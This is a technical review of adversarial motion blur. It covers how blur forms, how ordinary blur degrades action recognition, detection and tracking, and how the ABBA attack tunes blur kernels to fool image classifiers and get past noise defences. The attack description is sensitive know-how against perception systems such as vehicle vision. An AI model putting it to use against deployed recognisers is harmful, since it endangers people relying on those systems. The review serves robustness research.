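# Adversarial motion blur against video recognition and deblurring defences

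## How motion blur forms in a video frame

Motion blur is the smearing of an image along the path that the camera or subject travels while the shutter is open. In video it can spoil many frames in a row, and software that recognises what a video shows, such as a driverless car's perception system, has to work with the smeared frames. Most motion blur is accidental, caused by speed and poor light. In adversarial motion blur, an attacker chooses the direction, length or weights of the blur, by editing the frames or disturbing the camera, so that the software makes a mistake. One defence is to deblur the frames before recognition, but how well this can work depends on what the blur has removed.

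### The frame as an average

A camera sensor collects light over a short interval, the exposure time. If the picture on the sensor shifts during that interval, each pixel receives light from several scene points in turn. Chen and Clark (2025), in *Image as an IMU*, write the outcome as an integral. With I(t) for the picture on the sensor at instant t, and T for the exposure time:

blurred frame = g( (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ I(t) dt )

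The part inside the brackets is an average over time. The function g is the tone curve, which the camera uses to convert amounts of light into stored pixel values. It is applied after averaging, and the order affects the result. If a pixel receives black for half the exposure and full white for the other half, the average light is 0.5, which the common sRGB curve stores as 188 on a scale of 0 to 255. Averaging the stored values 0 and 255 instead gives about 128, which is visibly too dark. Chen and Clark therefore undo the tone curve before averaging frames and reapply it afterwards. If pixel values are proportional to light, the formula reduces to the average.

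Researchers who simulate blur replace the integral with the mean of N sharp images. *SloMoDeblur* (2025), a smartphone dataset, averages 30 consecutive frames filmed at 240 frames a second to simulate an exposure of 1/8 second. Very fast motion close to the lens can still leave step-like traces, because the object moves too far between frames. Ordinary footage has larger gaps between frames, so *DeblurNVS* (2026) first fills them with interpolated frames and then averages 5, 7, 9 or 11 frames at a time.

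Taking the mean gives each instant the same share, 1/N. In *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (2021), Guo, Cheng and colleagues treat these shares as accumulation weights. They multiply each instantaneous image by its own weight, pixel by pixel, and add up the results. Setting every weight to 1/N reproduces realistic blur, but an attacker working in software can also choose unequal weights, which a normal shutter does not allow. Some hardware does produce unequal weights. The microbolometers in thermal cameras respond slowly and give more weight to the most recent instants, so their blur has a fading tail (*Pixel-Wise Motion Deblurring of Thermal Videos*, 2020).

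### Blur as convolution

Now let the whole picture slide across the sensor without changing in any other way. Every instantaneous image is then a shifted copy of one sharp image x, and the average over time becomes a weighted sum over shifts:

y(u) = Σₛ k(s) x(u − s) + n(u)

Here y(u) is the blurred value at pixel u, k(s) is the share of the exposure that the picture spends displaced by s, and n is sensor noise. This sum is a convolution, abbreviated to y = k * x + n. The set of weights k is the blur kernel, also called the point spread function because it is the shape into which a single bright point spreads. *Non-uniform Blur Kernel Estimation via Adaptive Basis Decomposition* (2021) gives the physical constraints that no weight is negative, because there is no negative light, and that the weights sum to one, because blurring conserves energy.

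A blur kernel shows how long the image stayed at each position during the exposure, but not the order in which it reached them. The weights are larger where the image moved slowly and smaller where it moved quickly. Leftward and rightward motion at the same speed leave identical horizontal streaks, so Chen and Clark have to use the neighbouring frames to determine which way the camera moved.

For steady motion in a straight line, the kernel is defined by its direction and its blur length, which is the distance in pixels that an image point travels during the exposure. An object that crosses the frame at 300 pixels a second, filmed with an exposure of 1/60 second, has a blur length of 300 × 1/60 = 5 pixels. Halving the exposure time halves the blur length but makes the frame darker or noisier.

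Blur length differs from optical flow, which is the displacement of a pixel from one frame to the next. If the shutter is open half the time, an object moving steadily by 10 pixels between frames leaves a blur 5 pixels long. Korčák and Matas (2023) use this relationship in *Video shutter angle estimation using optical flow and linear blur*. At constant speed, blur length divided by optical flow equals exposure time divided by the frame interval, and this ratio must be the same everywhere in the frame. Deleting every second frame of a clip doubles the flow but leaves the blur unchanged, so the ratio halves. Blur added by editing could also disrupt the relationship. The method is still a rough tampering detector. Its best average error was 0.039 on clips with true ratios from 0.015 to 0.36, and it often failed at ratios below 0.1.

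### What five pixels of blur remove

The kernel for the 5-pixel example is a box, with five weights of 1/5 in a row and zero elsewhere. Each blurred pixel is the mean of five neighbouring pixels along the direction of motion. Take a step edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, with pixel values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. After the blur, the values are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1, so the sudden jump becomes an even ramp. The blur also widens objects along the direction of motion. *Coded Exposure Photography* (Raskar, Agrawal and Tumblin, 2006) gives a formula for the blurred width of an object on a black background, by which a bar 20 pixels wide smears over 20 + 5 − 1 = 24 pixels.

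Edges tell only part of the story. An image is also a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine, and a convolution changes the contrast of each pattern separately. The factor by which it does so is the transfer function, the Fourier transform of the kernel. *Moving Average Filters*, a chapter of The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, gives it for a box of any length. For five pixels it is

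H(f) = sin(5πf) / (5 sin(πf)), with H(0) = 1

where f is the spatial frequency in cycles per pixel. The scale ends at 0.5, since a stripe pattern on a pixel grid needs at least two pixels per cycle.

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Stripes repeat every | Contrast that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (uniform brightness) | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 pixels | 65% |
| 0.2 | 5 pixels | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 pixels | 25%, with light and dark swapped |
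| 0.4 | 2.5 pixels | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 pixels | 20% |

The zeros at 0.2 and 0.4 occur because each pixel collects light over a whole number of stripe cycles during the exposure, so every pixel ends up the same grey. Stripes at 0.2 repeat every 5 pixels and slide by exactly one cycle, while those at 0.4 slide by two. *The Running-Sum Lowpass Filter* derives both zeros by counting the whole cycles that fit in a five-sample window.

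At a zero, the blur removes the stripe pattern completely. A scene with those stripes and a scene without them produce the same frame, so no processing of that frame alone can tell them apart. Near a zero, a faint trace of the pattern remains, but amplifying it also amplifies the noise. Longer blurs have more zeros, and the first is at a lower frequency. A 10-pixel box blur has zeros at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 cycles per pixel. Blur removes detail only along the direction of motion, so a horizontal blur leaves horizontal stripes unchanged, however fine they are.

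The zeros occur because the shutter stays open continuously. Raskar and colleagues avoided them by opening and closing the shutter in an irregular pattern during the exposure, which changes the weights in the kernel.

### When one kernel is not enough

The convolution model requires every image point to follow the same path. If the paths differ, each pixel needs its own kernel, and the sum becomes y(u) = Σₛ kᵤ(s) x(u − s) + n(u). *Estimation of non-uniform motion blur using a patch-based regression convolutional neural network* (2024) uses an equivalent formula, which reduces to ordinary convolution when all the kernels are equal. Estimating a kernel for every pixel from a blurred frame is far harder than estimating a single one.

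Blur from a handheld camera usually comes from rotation. In *Non-uniform Deblurring for Shaken Images*, Whyte, Sivic and colleagues consider a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a blur of 10 pixels. To produce that blur by moving sideways, the camera must travel 1 cm if the subject is 1 metre away and 30 cm if it is 30 metres away. Turning the camera by about 0.6 degrees produces the same blur at any distance, and moving one hand a millimetre relative to the other is enough to turn it that far. If the camera rolls by the same angle around its line of sight, the centre of the picture stays sharp while a point 500 pixels from the centre blurs by about 5 pixels. Whyte and colleagues conclude that a single blur kernel may be sufficient for the whole image when the focal length is long and the camera does not roll.

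When the camera changes position, blur depends on depth. A sideways shift moves the image of a point by the focal length times the shift, divided by the distance to the point, so near things blur more than far ones. For a hand tremor of 3 mm, *Depth-Aware Image Compositing Model for Parallax Camera Motion Blur* (2023) finds that this variation is negligible in distant scenes but significant when the closest object is within 10 cm of the lens. A camera on a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 25 cm during a 1/60-second exposure, which is enough for depth to affect blur at street distances too.

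The model fails for moving objects even when the camera is on a tripod. A passing car blurs while the road behind it stays sharp. Each pixel along the car's outline collects light from the car for part of the exposure and from the road for the rest, so neither the car's kernel nor the road's is correct there. Many video cameras also have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a frame one after another. If the motion changes between rows, the kernel changes too.

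### Defocus and Gaussian blur

Defocus blur and Gaussian blur look similar to motion blur but behave differently. Defocus depends on an object's distance from the plane on which the lens is focused, so it appears even when nothing moves, and a shorter exposure does not remove it. *Deep Image Deblurring* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual kernel as a disc of radius r with constant weight 1/(πr²), which spreads light equally in all directions. Gaussian blur is mostly a convenience of image processing. Its weights fall off smoothly with distance, in proportion to exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²)). Its transfer function is also Gaussian, so it weakens higher frequencies more but removes none completely. A recogniser that copes with Gaussian blur may therefore still fail on a directional smear that removes some frequencies entirely. Real frames often combine types of blur, for instance when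 a fast object is also out of focus.

### Recognition systems and attacks on them

Video recognition covers several tasks. Action recognition assigns a label such as "opening a door" to a clip. Object detection draws a box around each object in a frame and assigns it a class and a confidence score. Tracking starts from one object marked in the first frame and predicts its position and size in every later frame.

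An adversarial example is an input altered to change a model's prediction while still resembling the original. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to add a perturbation δ, with its size kept below a limit ε, that moves the model's output as far as possible from its original value. The attack is untargeted if any wrong prediction will do, and targeted if the prediction must be a particular wrong one.

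A small limit on the change to each pixel suits motion blur poorly. In one illustration, a network misclassifies a photograph of a robin after changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, under 2% of the brightness range. The 5-pixel box blur changes the two pixels beside the step edge by 40%. A blur attack has to limit the blur length and weights instead, and it avoids notice by resembling an ordinary camera fault.

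The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes they are allowed to make. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the object detector but can obtain its classes and confidence scores. An attacker can also build an example against their own model and rely on it to transfer to a different one. A defence is best tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence and targets the whole system. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

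The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model errs as the attacker wanted. Papers differ on which inputs they include in the denominator. Guo, Qian and colleagues divide by all adversarial examples, while Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clips correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 30 of those, while the 20 it already got wrong stay wrong. The first method gives a success rate of 50%, and the second gives 37.5%. For detectors, researchers often instead report the drop in mean average precision, a score that combines the placement of the boxes with their labels.

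A success rate also needs a baseline. Xia and colleagues attack video models with a printed texture rather than blur. In their action recognition tests, the optimised texture succeeded on 26.0% of held-out clips, averaged over three models, while a plain black patch in the same place succeeded on 6.4%. The matching control for adversarial motion blur is ordinary blur of the same length.

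## What ordinary motion blur does to video recognition

Ordinary motion blur is blur that was not designed to cause errors, whether a camera recorded it or a researcher added it for a test. How much it reduces accuracy depends on the task. Swimming and cooking look different even in a badly blurred clip, because colours and large shapes survive. But telling which way a hand turned a key, or drawing a tight box around a cyclist, requires detail that the blur may have removed.

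### Texture, outlines and optical flow

Motion blur removes detail only along the direction of motion, so a car passing from left to right loses the vertical gaps around its doors but keeps the horizontal line of its roof. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, suspected that this uneven loss impairs convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across the picture. These networks learn textures at several sizes but always in the same proportions, whereas a blurred texture is coarse along one axis and fine along the other. To test the idea, Sayed and Brostow shrank each image along the blur direction before detection, using the true blur kernel. The method looked unpromising, so the uneven loss is probably not the main problem, although they caution that a more mature version might do better.

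Blur also shifts and widens outlines. Researchers score a detected box by its intersection over union, the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover, and often require at least 0.5. Suppose an object 20 pixels wide smears to the right with a blur length of 21 pixels, which makes it 40 pixels wide. A detector that boxes the whole smear scores 20/40 = 0.5 against a label drawn on the sharp image, and with any longer blur its answer counts as an error.

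Part of the measured loss in accuracy therefore comes from disagreement about where a blurred object is. Sayed and Brostow reduced this disagreement by centring the blur kernel, so that the label marks the object's average position during the exposure. Detectors they trained without centring scored up to 8 to 10 points lower in mean average precision under the most severe blur.

Optical flow becomes unreliable for a different reason. A flow estimator matches local patterns between two frames. Brightness hardly changes along a streak, so many displacements fit about equally well, and if the speed changes between frames, the pattern is smeared differently in each. *RobustSpring* (2025) is a benchmark that measures how much estimated flow changes when the frames are corrupted. In *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (2026), motion blur changed the estimates by 1.54 pixels, compared with 0.59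 for defocus and 4.29 for zoom blur, the radial smear from a camera moving forward quickly. These figures compare the model's output with its output on clean frames, so they measure instability, not error.

Blur affects coarse motion information less. *Active Sampling for Ultra-Low-Bit-Rate Video Compression via Conditional Controlled Diffusion* (2026) describes a compression system that rebuilds video from a few sharp keyframes and the paths of tracked points. Blurring the tracker's input with kernels of size 11 and 21 raised the perceptual error of the rebuilt video by only 0.7% and 2.8%. This evidence is indirect because the rebuilding step may hide small tracking errors.

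### Help from neighbouring frames

A video model has an advantage over an image model if the blur varies from frame to frame. Suppose one frame has a blur length of 5 pixels and the next, after the camera slows down, has 4. The blur in the first frame completely removes stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. The second frame keeps 25% of their contrast (by the same transfer function, with 4 in place of 5), so a model that combines the frames can recover the pattern.

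If every frame has the same 5-pixel blur in the same direction, the stripes are missing from all of them. Thirty-two such frames contain no more of the pattern than one does, and averaging them only reduces the noise.

*Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (2025) tests trackers built on SAM 2, a segmentation model that keeps a memory of earlier frames. In a clip of a falling rubber, every tracker lost the object on one strongly blurred frame. Most trackers recover from such failures within a frame or two, but EfficientTAM missed the rubber for three more.

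*Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) tests how blur affects UniPi, a method that infers a robot's actions from a video of the task. Every frame was replaced with an average over a sliding window of N frames, which left no sharp frames. The difference between two successive averages is (I(t+N) − I(t))/N, so the blur spreads each movement over more frames, with less change between them. UniPi's success rate fell from 52% on clean video to 16%, 4% and 2% for windows of 3, 5 and 10 frames. A second method, which also uses a learned model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions, still succeeded 82% of the time with the 10-frame window, which suggests that knowledge from outside the video can replace some of the information missing from the frames.

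Many benchmarks resemble the harder case, in which no frame stays sharp. *INFACT* (2026), which tests video-language models for false statements, applies the same straight-line blur to every frame of a clip. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticises the broader practice of corrupting videos frame by frame without regard to how the frames relate. Uniform blur removes the sharp frames a model could have used, so it may exaggerate the harm that ordinary motion blur does to recognition. It also smears a parked car as much as a moving one, so the blur no longer indicates speed.

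### Action recognition, from 2021 to now

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, trained eight models on clean clips and tested them under 12 corruptions at five severities. One dataset, Mini Kinetics, has 200 classes of activity, many recognisable from the scene. The other, Mini SSV2, has 87 classes of hand movements with everyday objects, where the label often depends on the motion itself. Averaged over the severities, motion blur lowered the models' accuracy by 11.4 to 22.4 percentage points on Mini Kinetics and by 15.4 to 28.4 on Mini SSV2.

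TimeSformer lost the least accuracy on both datasets. It is a transformer, a network that can relate any part of a clip to any other. TAM, the only model built purely from two-dimensional convolutions, lost the most.

*A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022; conference version 2023) reports the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps on the full datasets. Under motion blur on Kinetics-400, the transformers MViT and TimeSformer kept 82% and 75%, while four convolutional networks kept 63% to 70%. On Something-Something v2 (SSV2), however, the convolutional network X3D kept more than TimeSformer, at 77% compared with 73%.

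That conflicts with the earlier benchmark, where X3D kept only 57% on Mini SSV2 and TimeSformer 75%. Among other differences in set-up, Yi and colleagues gave every model 32 frames, while Schiappa and colleagues used published models with their original settings of 16 frames for X3D and 8 for TimeSformer. A general claim that transformers withstand motion blur better is therefore too strong.

How a model is trained seems to matter at least as much. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tested newer video encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and 2.1, on Something-Something v2. The V-JEPA models learn by predicting abstract features of hidden parts of a video, without reconstructing pixels. Of six corruptions at the highest severity, motion blur and brightness changes harmed them least. TimeSformer, the most robust model of 2021, deteriorated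 faster than V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE when results were averaged over all six corruptions.

The same experiments show that feature similarity can be a misleading measure of robustness. VideoPrism, another recent encoder, produced almost identical features for clean and corrupted clips, yet it kept the smallest share of its accuracy. The small changes in its features apparently affected the information needed to tell the classes apart.

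### Video-language models

Current video-language models answer questions about a clip instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with multiple-choice questions. On daily-life clips with synthetic motion blur, accuracy ranged from 58.5% for the 2-billion-parameter Ovis2.5 to 84.4% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models were consistently more accurate, and the smallest scored 59.4%.

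Every model scored 3 to 9 points lower on defocused clips than on motion-blurred ones, though the two sets used different clips. Across all twelve corruptions, which include rain, fog and transmission errors, the models lost 7.8 to 11.4 points compared with clean versions of the same videos.

*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) gives separate before-and-after scores for motion blur, in tests that draw on two video-reasoning benchmarks. Of two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 44.3 to 37.7 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 26.9 to 17.0. Robust-TO, which its developers trained to cope with degraded video, fell only from 57.3 to 54.1. Blur may not account for the whole loss, because the pipeline that produced the blurred clips can also shuffle the frames. He, Boo and Yoon (2026) describe that pipeline in *Are Video Reasoning Models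 Ready to Go Outside?*

### Detection and tracking

Sayed and Brostow measured how motion blur affects Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that processes one image at a time. They used three datasets with sharp and blurred versions of each scene, and treated a stronger detector's output on the sharp versions as the correct answer. The table compares their results with those for whole clips. Detection is scored by mean average precision, and the other tests by accuracy on their own questions or classes. Blur severity also differs between tests, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

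| Task and model | Test | Sharp | Blurred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action recognition, TimeSformer | Mini Kinetics (Yi and colleagues) | 82.2 | 70.8 | 86% |
| Action recognition, TimeSformer | Mini SSV2 (Yi and colleagues) | 60.5 | 45.1 | 75% |
| Action recognition, TAM | Mini SSV2 (Yi and colleagues) | 61.8 | 33.4 | 54% |
| Video questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Video reasoning (*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration*) | 44.3 | 37.7 | 85% |
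| Video questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video reasoning (*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration*) | 26.9 | 17.0 | 63% |
| Detection, Faster R-CNN | GoPro (Sayed and Brostow) | 35.9 | 19.6 | 55% |
| Detection, Faster R-CNN | REDS (Sayed and Brostow) | 42.0 | 24.4 | 58% |
| Detection, Faster R-CNN | RealBlur (Sayed and Brostow) | 42.4 | 29.0 | 68% |

Object detection performs badly under motion blur, as one would expect, since it must identify and locate every object, here from a single frame.

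In tracking, though, a little blur can help. For *Effects of Blur and Deblurring to Visual Object Tracking*, Guo, Feng and colleagues (2019) took 100 videos filmed at 240 frames a second, averaged 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 successive frames, and kept every eighth result to make video at 30 frames a second. They ran 23 trackers on all five versions. Compared with their scores on the sharpest version, 17 trackers did better with 2-frame averages, 14 with 4-frame averages, 7 with 8-frame averages and 2 with 16-frame averages. They suggest that averaging neighbouring frames adds information that helps separate the target from its background.

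The heaviest blur level exceeds what a normal camera can produce at 30 frames a second. It combines 16 frames shot at 240 frames a second, which amounts to an exposure of 1/15 second, but the frames of the finished video are only 1/30 second apart. The 8-frame level corresponds to a shutter that stays open for that whole interval. The trackers also started from a sharp first frame, which a real system may not have.

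The effect of blur also depended on the features a tracker uses. Trackers that compare raw brightness were usually inaccurate but lost little accuracy to blur. ECO, which uses neural network features, had the highest average accuracy of all 23 trackers but lost some at every blur level.

### Synthetic and captured blur

Most of these figures come from synthetic blur. GoPro and REDS fall between synthetic and captured blur, because their blurred images are averages of real high-speed footage. Only RealBlur contains blur that a camera recorded in a single exposure. It was made with two cameras with linked shutters, which photographed the same scene with a long and a short exposure. Faster R-CNN lost 13.4 points on RealBlur, 16.2 on GoPro and 17.6 on REDS. The scenes and blur lengths differ, so these results do not prove that captured blur is milder, but the drop on RealBlur confirms that the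 damage is not just a by-product of simulation.

Blur seldom occurs alone in captured video. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) presents 42 drone sequences that combine blur with violent camera movement and abrupt changes of scale. A tracker could fail on them for any of these reasons.

The same difficulty affects *Learning Motion Blur Robust Vision Transformers for Real-Time UAV Tracking* (2024), which introduces a drone tracker trained to withstand blur. On real clips labelled "motion blur", the tracker beat the best of 14 rivals by 1.2 points of precision and 0.4 points of success rate. On clips labelled for scale changes, its lead was larger, at 3.5 and 3.0 points. Either the training helped with something other than blur, or the labels do not separate the problems well.

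Rankings from synthetic tests may not hold on real footage either. GRAPE-Bench has no captured motion blur, but it tests models on both simulated and real rain, snow, fog and darkness. MiniCPM-V 4.5 outscored the 8-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 under all four simulated conditions but scored lower under all four real ones. The videos and questions also differed, so the simulation may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, a model's rank under synthetic blur is weak evidence of its rank on footage from a shaking camera.

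### What training on blurred frames recovers

All these losses may have occurred because the models had mostly seen sharp frames in training. If that were the only cause, training on blurred frames would eliminate the losses.

Yi and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, 3D ResNet-18, on 40 classes. After training on clean clips, it scored 78.9% on clean video and 71.8% on motion-blurred video. After training only on clips with medium blur, it scored 75.7% on blurred video, recovering 3.9 of the 7.1 points lost to blur, but its accuracy on clean video fell to 71.3%. The blur-trained network did better on blurred clips than on sharp ones, which is strong evidence that much of the original loss came from training without blurred clips.

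The remaining 3.2-point loss may overstate how much information the blur removed. The network was trained at one severity and tested at five, so better training might have recovered more.

Sayed and Brostow recovered about half of the object detection performance lost to blur. They first retrained Faster R-CNN on a mixture of 10% sharp and 90% blurred images. On GoPro, this raised its score on blurred images from 19.6 to 26.5 but lowered its score on sharp images from 35.9 to 32.4. They then trained separate networks for different kinds of blur and added a small model that estimates the blur and picks the network. The best version scored 28.2 on blurred images and 34.9 on sharp ones. It recovered 52% of the score lost to blur on GoPro, 46% on REDS and 55% on RealBlur.

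General-purpose robustness training did not achieve this. Sayed and Brostow trained the detector with AugMix, which randomly mixes image changes, but used only the changes to pixel values. The detector scored 19.1 on blurred GoPro images. Yi and colleagues found that training a 3D ResNet-18 on random noise lowered its accuracy on blurred Mini Kinetics clips from 53.4% to 45.4%. The benefit of robustness training may also depend on the architecture, since Schiappa and colleagues found that training on corrupted video helped convolutional networks more than transformers.

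Training can teach a model to expect smeared outlines and to rely on cues that survive blur, such as colour, setting and overall shape. It cannot restore a pattern that falls at a zero of the transfer function in every frame.

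## Choosing a blur that fools an image classifier

Ordinary motion blur already causes errors, so the simplest attack is to blur a picture until the classifier fails. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing image classifiers, includes one that searches for the smallest amount of Gaussian blur that changes the predicted label. This attack can adjust only the blur's strength.

*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a motion-based adversarial blur attack, ABBA, that gives the attacker many more choices. ABBA tunes the blur's direction, length and accumulation weights together, and appears to be the first attack to optimise motion blur in this way. It works on single photographs. It is a white-box attack because it needs the classifier's gradients, which show how small changes to the blur would affect the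 output.

### A separate kernel for every pixel

The least restricted version, ABBA-pixel, gives every pixel its own blur kernel. It uses the formula for blur that varies across a picture, without the noise term:

x̃(u) = Σₛ kᵤ(s) x(u − s)

Here x is the sharp picture, x̃ is the attacked one, and kᵤ(s) is the weight of a neighbour at distance s when blurring pixel u. The attack searches for the weights that maximise the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability assigned to the correct label falls. Each pixel's weights must add up to one, the largest must stay on the pixel itself, and at most ε of them may be nonzero. With ε = 1 the picture does not change, and larger values allow heavier blur.

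The result looks more like noise than blur. Because the weights add up to one, the change at each pixel is

x̃(u) − x(u) = Σₛ kᵤ(s) [x(u − s) − x(u)]

which is a weighted sum of the brightness differences between the pixel and its neighbours. Take a pixel of brightness 120 with a neighbour of 100 on its left and one of 140 on its right. Weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, from left to right, darken it to 114. Reversing them brightens it to 126. Nothing requires the next pixel to change in the same direction, so the attack can brighten one and darken the other. In a real photograph, adjacent points on a moving object follow almost the same path and have almost the same kernel.

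### Moving the object and the background

To make the blur look natural, ABBA imitates a scene in which an object and its background both move. A program called PoolNet first marks the most prominent object, which divides the picture into two regions. ABBA then shifts the object along one straight path and the background along another, in N equal steps, and adds up the shifted copies:

x̃(u) = Σᵢ kᵤ(i) [O(u, iθₒ/N) + B(u, iθ_b/N)], for i = 1 to N

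O is the picture with everything but the object blacked out, and B is the picture with only the object blacked out. The vectors θₒ and θ_b are the full shifts of the object and the background. All pixels in a region share the same weights.

ABBA gives the attacker far fewer numbers to tune than ABBA-pixel does. On a picture 299 pixels square, the input size of the classifier Inception-v3, ABBA-pixel with 15 weights per pixel has about 1.3 million numbers to tune, while ABBA has 30 weights and four shift components.

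The result still differs from real motion blur. A real object hides the background behind it, but the formula adds the two together where they overlap and leaves black gaps where they separate. The unequal weights also imply that the object moves more slowly at some points on its path than at others, and that the background changes speed at different moments.

The search starts from the sharp picture, with no shifts and all the weight on one copy. In each round, ABBA builds the blurred picture and calculates the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. It passes that gradient back to the weights and shifts through a spatial transformer, a differentiable network component that moves images. It then adjusts the weights and shifts to raise the loss. The search ends when the classifier makes a mistake or after 10 rounds.

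The attack is untargeted, but the same search can instead minimise the loss for a chosen label.

### Results on the competition pictures

Guo and colleagues tested ABBA on pictures from the NeurIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. They allowed up to 15 non-zero weights and shifts of up to 40% of the picture's width and height. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for pictures made to fool Inception-v3 and tested on both it and other classifiers. The last two columns cover defences against adversarial noise.

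| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-ResNet-v2, hardened | HGD denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| ABBA | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 | 31.0 |
| ABBA-pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| MI-FGSM (noise) | 97.8 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TI-DIM (noise) | 98.5 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

MI-FGSM adds noise in repeated small steps, each guided by the current and earlier gradients. It succeeded far more often than ABBA against Inception-v3, which is unsurprising given how few numbers ABBA can change. When ABBA had the gradients of the other three standard classifiers, it did somewhat better against them than against Inception-v3, succeeding 71.6% to 74.9% of the time. Against standard classifiers it had not been tuned for, it succeeded 29.7% to 44.2% of the time.

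Treating the object and background separately contributed little to these results. Applying one motion and one set of weights to the whole picture still fooled Inception-v3 in 62.4% of cases, 3.2 percentage points fewer than ABBA. Blurring only the object succeeded in 21.0% of cases and blurring only the background in 30.9%, so the classifier evidently relied on the background too.

Much looser limits on the weights and shifts raised ABBA's success rate against Inception-v3 to 94.8%, but made the blur easier to see. Motion at around 45 degrees worked best, partly because the test limits horizontal and vertical shifts separately, which allows a diagonal path about 41% longer than a horizontal one.

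To explain why ABBA's pictures transfer, Guo and colleagues looked for the part of each attacked picture that caused the mistake. They pasted as little of the attacked picture as possible into the original while still lowering the correct label's score. The areas they found were similar across four classifiers for ABBA but differed more for MI-FGSM. Blur may damage features that many classifiers share, although this correlation cannot establish the cause.

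### Why noise defences fail against blur

ABBA overtakes MI-FGSM in the table's last two columns, which cover the defences. MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 46.4% on the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 to 9.5% on a version trained with adversarial noise, while ABBA's rose from 29.7% to 41.2%. Against HGD, which tries to remove adversarial noise before classification, MI-FGSM succeeded with 6.9% of its pictures and ABBA with 31.0%.

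These defences prepare a classifier for small changes added to a picture that still contains all its detail, whereas blur removes detail. Training a network to tolerate faint speckles doesn't help when the edge of a wing is missing, and a denoiser has no added pattern to subtract.

Other experiments support this explanation. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), models trained on noisy pictures improved on new noisy pictures but gained almost nothing on blurred ones. Models trained on Gaussian blur showed the opposite pattern. The explanation also fits Yi and colleagues' finding that their noise-trained video network did worse on motion-blurred clips.

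Noise training does help against some unfamiliar attacks, but training against stronger noise can reduce the benefit. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, using six attacks that included artificial fog, snow and warping, but not motion blur. On their scale, a score of 100 roughly matches a network trained against the attack being tested. An ordinarily trained network averaged 14.0. Training against noise of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel raised the average to 42.2, but training against noise of up to 32 levels raised it only to 31.8, even though it gave better protection against noise itself.

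ABBA outperformed ordinary noise attacks such as MI-FGSM, but TI-DIM, a noise attack designed to transfer between models, was about as successful as ABBA on the hardened classifiers. Only ABBA-pixel, the version that looks like noise, clearly beat TI-DIM on all of them.

Guo and colleagues also seem to have counted successes inconsistently. Against another defence, a network that filters noise from its internal features, all seven noise attacks scored between 39% and 40%, although their strengths differ widely elsewhere. This is probably because the network already misclassified many of the pictures before any attack. But Gaussian blur on the object alone scored only 13.9% on the same network, so the blur results seem to leave out those earlier mistakes. If so, the figures overstate the noise attacks' success, and ABBA's lead on this network is larger than it appears.

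### Newer models

The classifiers in these tests are old (Inception-v3 dates from 2015), and there appears to be no published test of ABBA on current models. Evidence about ordinary blur gives some idea of how current models would respond.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) compares more recent designs with ResNet-50, another classifier from 2015, on pictures with ordinary motion blur. With ResNet-50's error set at 100, the error was 33 for the base-sized vision transformer (ViT), 51 for ConvNeXt and 62 for Swin. The smallest ViT's error was 107, so a newer design alone does not guarantee better results. These gains should make attacks harder, but resistance to ordinary blur need not carry over to blur chosen against a particular model.

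General-purpose models can still lose a lot of accuracy to blur when a task depends on small details. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tests whether models can work out how to operate appliances from what they see. Gemini-3-Flash completed 55.0% of the tasks with sharp pictures and 38.5% with strong Gaussian blur that was not optimised to fool it. It takes less blur to make a model misread an icon on a control panel than to make it mistake a car for a boat, so this decline is weak evidence of how often ABBA would change a simple label.

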